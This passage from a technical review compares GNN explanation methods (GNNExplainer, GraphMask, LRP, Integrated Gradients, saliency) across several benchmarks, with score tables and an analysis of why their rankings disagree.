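Ties don't fully explain GraphMask's results, because the same rule applied to the other methods. A trained GraphMask predictor would need about one pass per explanation, so times of 3 to 12 seconds suggest that the benchmark trained it separately for each prediction. If so, GraphMask would lose the protection against hindsight bias that shared training provides. Its edge stability of 0.80 to 0.89 was also the lowest in the benchmark.

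GNNExplainer's edge stability of 0.96 to 0.99 can be consistent with the weakly correlated rankings that Di Mauro and colleagues found between restarts. The stability measure compares whole lists of scores, and two masks with all their gates near 0.5 are almost proportional. If every gate were 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, two masks would have a stability of about 0.96 and unrelated rankings. A rank correlation would better test whether one run of GNNExplainer is enough.

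*Measuring What Matters* attributes the weakness of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to random perturbations and a lack of access to the model's internals. That can't fully explain GNNExplainer's weakness, because the method backpropagates through the network in every round.

The benchmark also included only explainers that score both features and edges, handle classification and regression for nodes and edges, and have an open-source licence. These rules excluded GNN-LRP, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs. The LRP in the table is the general method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, so its results don't show how well relevance propagation over walks performs.

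### A network that copies its neighbours' labels

Removing edges tests the order of the scores but doesn't reveal which edges the network used. *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) avoids this problem by setting a network's weights by hand. The network imitates label propagation, in which each unlabelled node adopts the majority label of its neighbours.

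With two classes, a node's vector starts as (1, 0), (0, 1) or, if its label is unknown, (0, 0). Each layer adds up the neighbours' vectors, subtracts the votes for one class from the votes for the other, and applies a ReLU. Before the next layer, the network rescales each vector to length 1 so that every node has one vote.

An edge counts as important if it belongs to a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction, so that removing only part of the set would not change it. For two-layer networks, Nerini and colleagues proved that the important edges include every edge on a path along which the predicted label travels to the target node. An edge that carries redundant evidence therefore counts as important, even when removing it alone would not change the prediction.

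Nerini and colleagues applied the network to random graphs and to three citation networks, with 80% of the nodes labelled. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. When relevant edges are rare, this measure penalizes irrelevant edges near the top of the ranking more than the area under the ROC curve does. The table gives the average score over 100 nodes per citation network, on a scale where a perfect score is 100. The numbers after the arrows include a correction described below.

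| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | OGBN-ArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 99.4 → 100.0 | 98.9 → 100.0 | 97.5 → 99.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 92.1 → 96.9 |
| GNNExplainer | 99.1 → 99.5 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 95.3 → 95.8 |
| Deconvolution | 91.3 → 99.7 | 95.3 → 98.7 | 65.7 → 96.2 |

The correction removes a common mistake, in which an explainer gives a high score to an arc into a neighbour but a low score to the arc from that neighbour to the target. A message that stops at the neighbour can't affect the prediction, so Nerini and colleagues lower the score of the first arc. This takes no extra passes through the network.

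LRP and Deconvolution did worse on dense random graphs, where most of their scores were close to zero. Multiplying the network's weights by a number below 1 brought both methods close to IG's performance without changing the network's classifications. The final sigmoid is a likely cause of the near-zero scores, because with many neighbours the raw output can be so large that the probability rounds to 1 and its gradient to 0. Explaining the raw output instead might have solved the problem without rescaling.

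The comparison provides little evidence about cost, because GNNExplainer ran for 10,000 rounds per prediction, 100 times the default in PyTorch Geometric. Each prediction therefore took 20,000 passes, compared with two for the edge gradient.

### When gradients vanish

Another set of hand-built networks gives a reason not to use gradient times input everywhere. *WOMBAT* contains 14 networks with up to seven layers, each of which detects one chemical pattern in molecules. It tests every network with two readouts, a maximum over the atoms and a soft "or" whose output stays at 1 once the pattern is present.

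Gradient times input did well on average under the maximum, but its performance dropped sharply under the soft "or", because the output levels off and the gradient is zero. IG improved under the soft "or", ranking the pattern's atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks, up from only one under the maximum.

These scores are for atoms, and *WOMBAT* warns against using its results as a general ranking of methods, because hand-built networks can't show how common a failure is in trained ones. They do show that changing the readout can reverse the ranking of two methods even when the network detects the same pattern. A quick check is to compare the edge gradient with occlusion for a few edges. If removing an edge changes the output although its gradient is zero, IG is worth the extra computation.

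GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were mostly no better than random in *WOMBAT*. A likely reason for GNNExplainer's result is that its gates start half open, which can keep a detector with a strict threshold switched off. When that happens, PyTorch Geometric fixes the scores at zero after the first round.

### Breast cancer and planted signals

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared saliency, IG, GNNExplainer and LRP (using the ε rule). They scored nodes, which represent genes, so their results apply only indirectly to edge scores.

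The first tests used small synthetic graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, in which known nodes carry a signal that determines the label. In a hub, the signal is in one node and its neighbours. In a pathway, it is in five connected nodes, and in a cascade, it grows along a chain of five. A three-layer network classified every test graph correctly. The table gives the share of the absolute scores assigned to the signal nodes, averaged over 20 test graphs.

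| Signal | IG | LRP | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The pathway and the cascade each make up 5 of 12 nodes, so equal scores for every node would give each a share of 0.42. Saliency and GNNExplainer were barely above that. But the test favours IG and LRP, because both multiply by the input in some form and the signal nodes had much larger features than the rest. When a single node determined the label, saliency ranked it first every time, GNNExplainer did so in 90% of cases, and IG and LRP in 70%.

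Higgins and colleagues then trained a network on gene activity in 1,222 breast-cancer samples, using a graph of associations between proteins. They examined how the scores were distributed around four genes with known roles in cancer (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC). They measured enrichment, which is the concentration of scores in a gene's immediate neighbourhood. They also measured the area under the ROC curve for ranking that neighbourhood above the rest of the graph, where a random ranking scores 0.5.

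| Method | Enrichment | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 4.4–11.2 | about 0.3 |
| LRP | 1.6–2.9 | about 0.4 |
| Saliency | about 2 | about 0.6 |
| GNNExplainer | below 0.3 | about 0.4 |

IG is best by one measure and worst by the other, which can happen if a few neighbours get very high scores and most get very low ones. Neither measure tests fidelity, since the network may classify tumours without relying on these four genes. IG also tended to give higher scores to well-connected genes. The score that Higgins and colleagues derived from IG had a rank correlation of 0.72 with a gene's number of connections.

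### Edge saliency against random edges

The comparisons so far mostly vary the explainer, but *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the explainer the same and varied the network. They scored edges by their gradients in eight models on eight node-classification datasets. For each test node, they selected the top 10% of edges within two steps of it and calculated the characterization score, which combines Fid⁺ and Fid⁻. They then subtracted the score of a random selection of the same size and multiplied the difference by 100.

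The lead over random edges averaged 31.3 for GFT and 24.3 for GIT, two models designed to transfer between graphs, and 27.2 for GraphSAGE. It averaged 14 or less for each of the other five models. On the citation network Cora, with the same scoring method and test, the lead was 11.6 for a GCN, 11.3 for a GAT and 30.2 for GraphSAGE.

Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models consistently give edge scores better than random edges. That seems too strong, since the weaker models' scores usually beat random edges too. A small lead over random edges may mean that the gradients rank the edges badly, or that the model depends so little on its edges that no selection would do much better than another. Adding occlusion to the test would help distinguish these cases. Occlusion ranks edges by their measured effects, so its lead should also be small if the model hardly uses its edges.

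### Why LRP's results conflict

GNN-LRP usually came first in its developers' own tests, while ordinary LRP was close to random in the link-prediction tests of Borile and colleagues. In newer tests, LRP was the best method on the large citation network tested by Nerini and colleagues, tied with IG on synthetic gene signals, and came fifth of eight on edges in most tasks of *Measuring What Matters*.

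Relevance propagation includes several different rules, and the choice between them can make a large difference. Higgins and colleagues compared four on the same kinds of synthetic signal. For hubs, pathways and cascades, the ε and γ rules placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes. The z⁺ rule, which passes relevance only to positive contributions, and the αβ rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, placed only about 55% to 67% on them.

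The 2026 benchmark also gives indirect evidence that the implementation matters. In a network of linear maps and ReLUs or leaky ReLUs without biases, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. If the benchmark's LRP had worked this way, the two methods would have tied. In node regression, however, gradient times input had a pertinence of 1.00 and LRP had 0.74. Both methods were used to explain the same predictions and were tested the same way, so neither the data nor the measure alone explains the gap. The remaining possible causes are the LRP rule, the biases, the treatment of attention, and the way relevance is passed to the edges.

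A developer can use the same identity to check an implementation by setting the biases of a small GIN to zero, running both LRP-0 and gradient times input, and comparing the scores. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the implementation is not computing LRP-0.

The type of task also seems to contribute. LRP's pertinence fell from 0.75 on node classification to 0.58 on edge classification, while gradient times input fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. The edge classifiers end in an inner product, and LRP has no single standard rule for dividing a product's relevance between its two factors. Borile and colleagues also used an inner product in the case where LRP did worst.

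LRP may succeed with the label-copying network because of its architecture, which has no biases and no attention. Those are two of the main places where relevance can be lost or where the rules need an arbitrary choice. Even networks of the same design can differ after training. In the main test by Higgins and colleagues, when a single node determined the label, LRP with the ε rule found that node first in 70% of cases. In their comparison of rules, where the networks classified only about 80% of graphs correctly, no rule found it first in more than about 33% of cases.

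The projection from walks to edges matters for GNN-LRP, but it can't explain the recent conflicts because none of these studies ran GNN-LRP. A decisive test would run several LRP rules and several projections on the same trained networks. Until then, the poor results for ordinary LRP are weak evidence about GNN-LRP, and GNN-LRP's good results don't justify using whatever LRP software is available.

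### Why GNNExplainer's rank varies

GNNExplainer scored between 95 and 99 out of 100 on the label-copying network but close to random in *Measuring What Matters*, partly because the two evaluations use different measures. The label-copying test measures only whether supporting edges rank above the rest, and an ideal mask without a size penalty marks exactly those edges. The mask gives a strong edge and a weak one almost the same value, but this doesn't lower its score on that test.

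Pertinence depends on the order of the top edges, because the curve stops when the prediction changes. If 40 edges have gates close to 1, their order is mostly noise, and removing the first ten is much like removing ten supporting edges at random. But removing ten supporting edges should usually affect the prediction more than removing any ten edges at random, so the measure can't explain the whole difference.

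Training length is another likely cause. With PyTorch Geometric's default of 100 rounds, the random start still affects the ranking. Nerini and colleagues trained for 10,000 rounds because the results kept improving, and that gives the gates time to separate fully. Most other comparisons use far fewer rounds. Higgins and colleagues, for example, used 100. The comparisons therefore differ in the method's settings as well as in the networks and data.

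GNNExplainer's accuracy also depends on the task. In tests by Kasanishi and colleagues, it found 87% of the edges in planted house patterns, close to the best result. On molecules it found only 44% of the edges in benzene rings, where random scoring found 36% and LIME found 99%. The nodes in the house graphs had no informative features, so the label depended on the pattern of connections. In molecules, messages also carry information about the atoms, and a small part of a ring may be enough to show that the molecule is aromatic.

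GNNExplainer's edge and feature scores can also differ in quality. For node classification, *Measuring What Matters* found a pertinence of 0.90 for its feature scores and 0.54 for its edge scores. A study that evaluates only features or nodes could therefore lead someone who needs a ranking of edges to choose GNNExplainer.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to chance. Tortorella (2025) argues that generated datasets are too easy and make explainers look more capable than they are, while datasets with realistic graphs are so scarce that comparisons on them are highly sensitive to statistical fluctuations. The way edges are removed can also change how methods rank. A difference of a few hundredths in score is therefore a weak reason to choose one method over another, especially if it comes from a single trained network.
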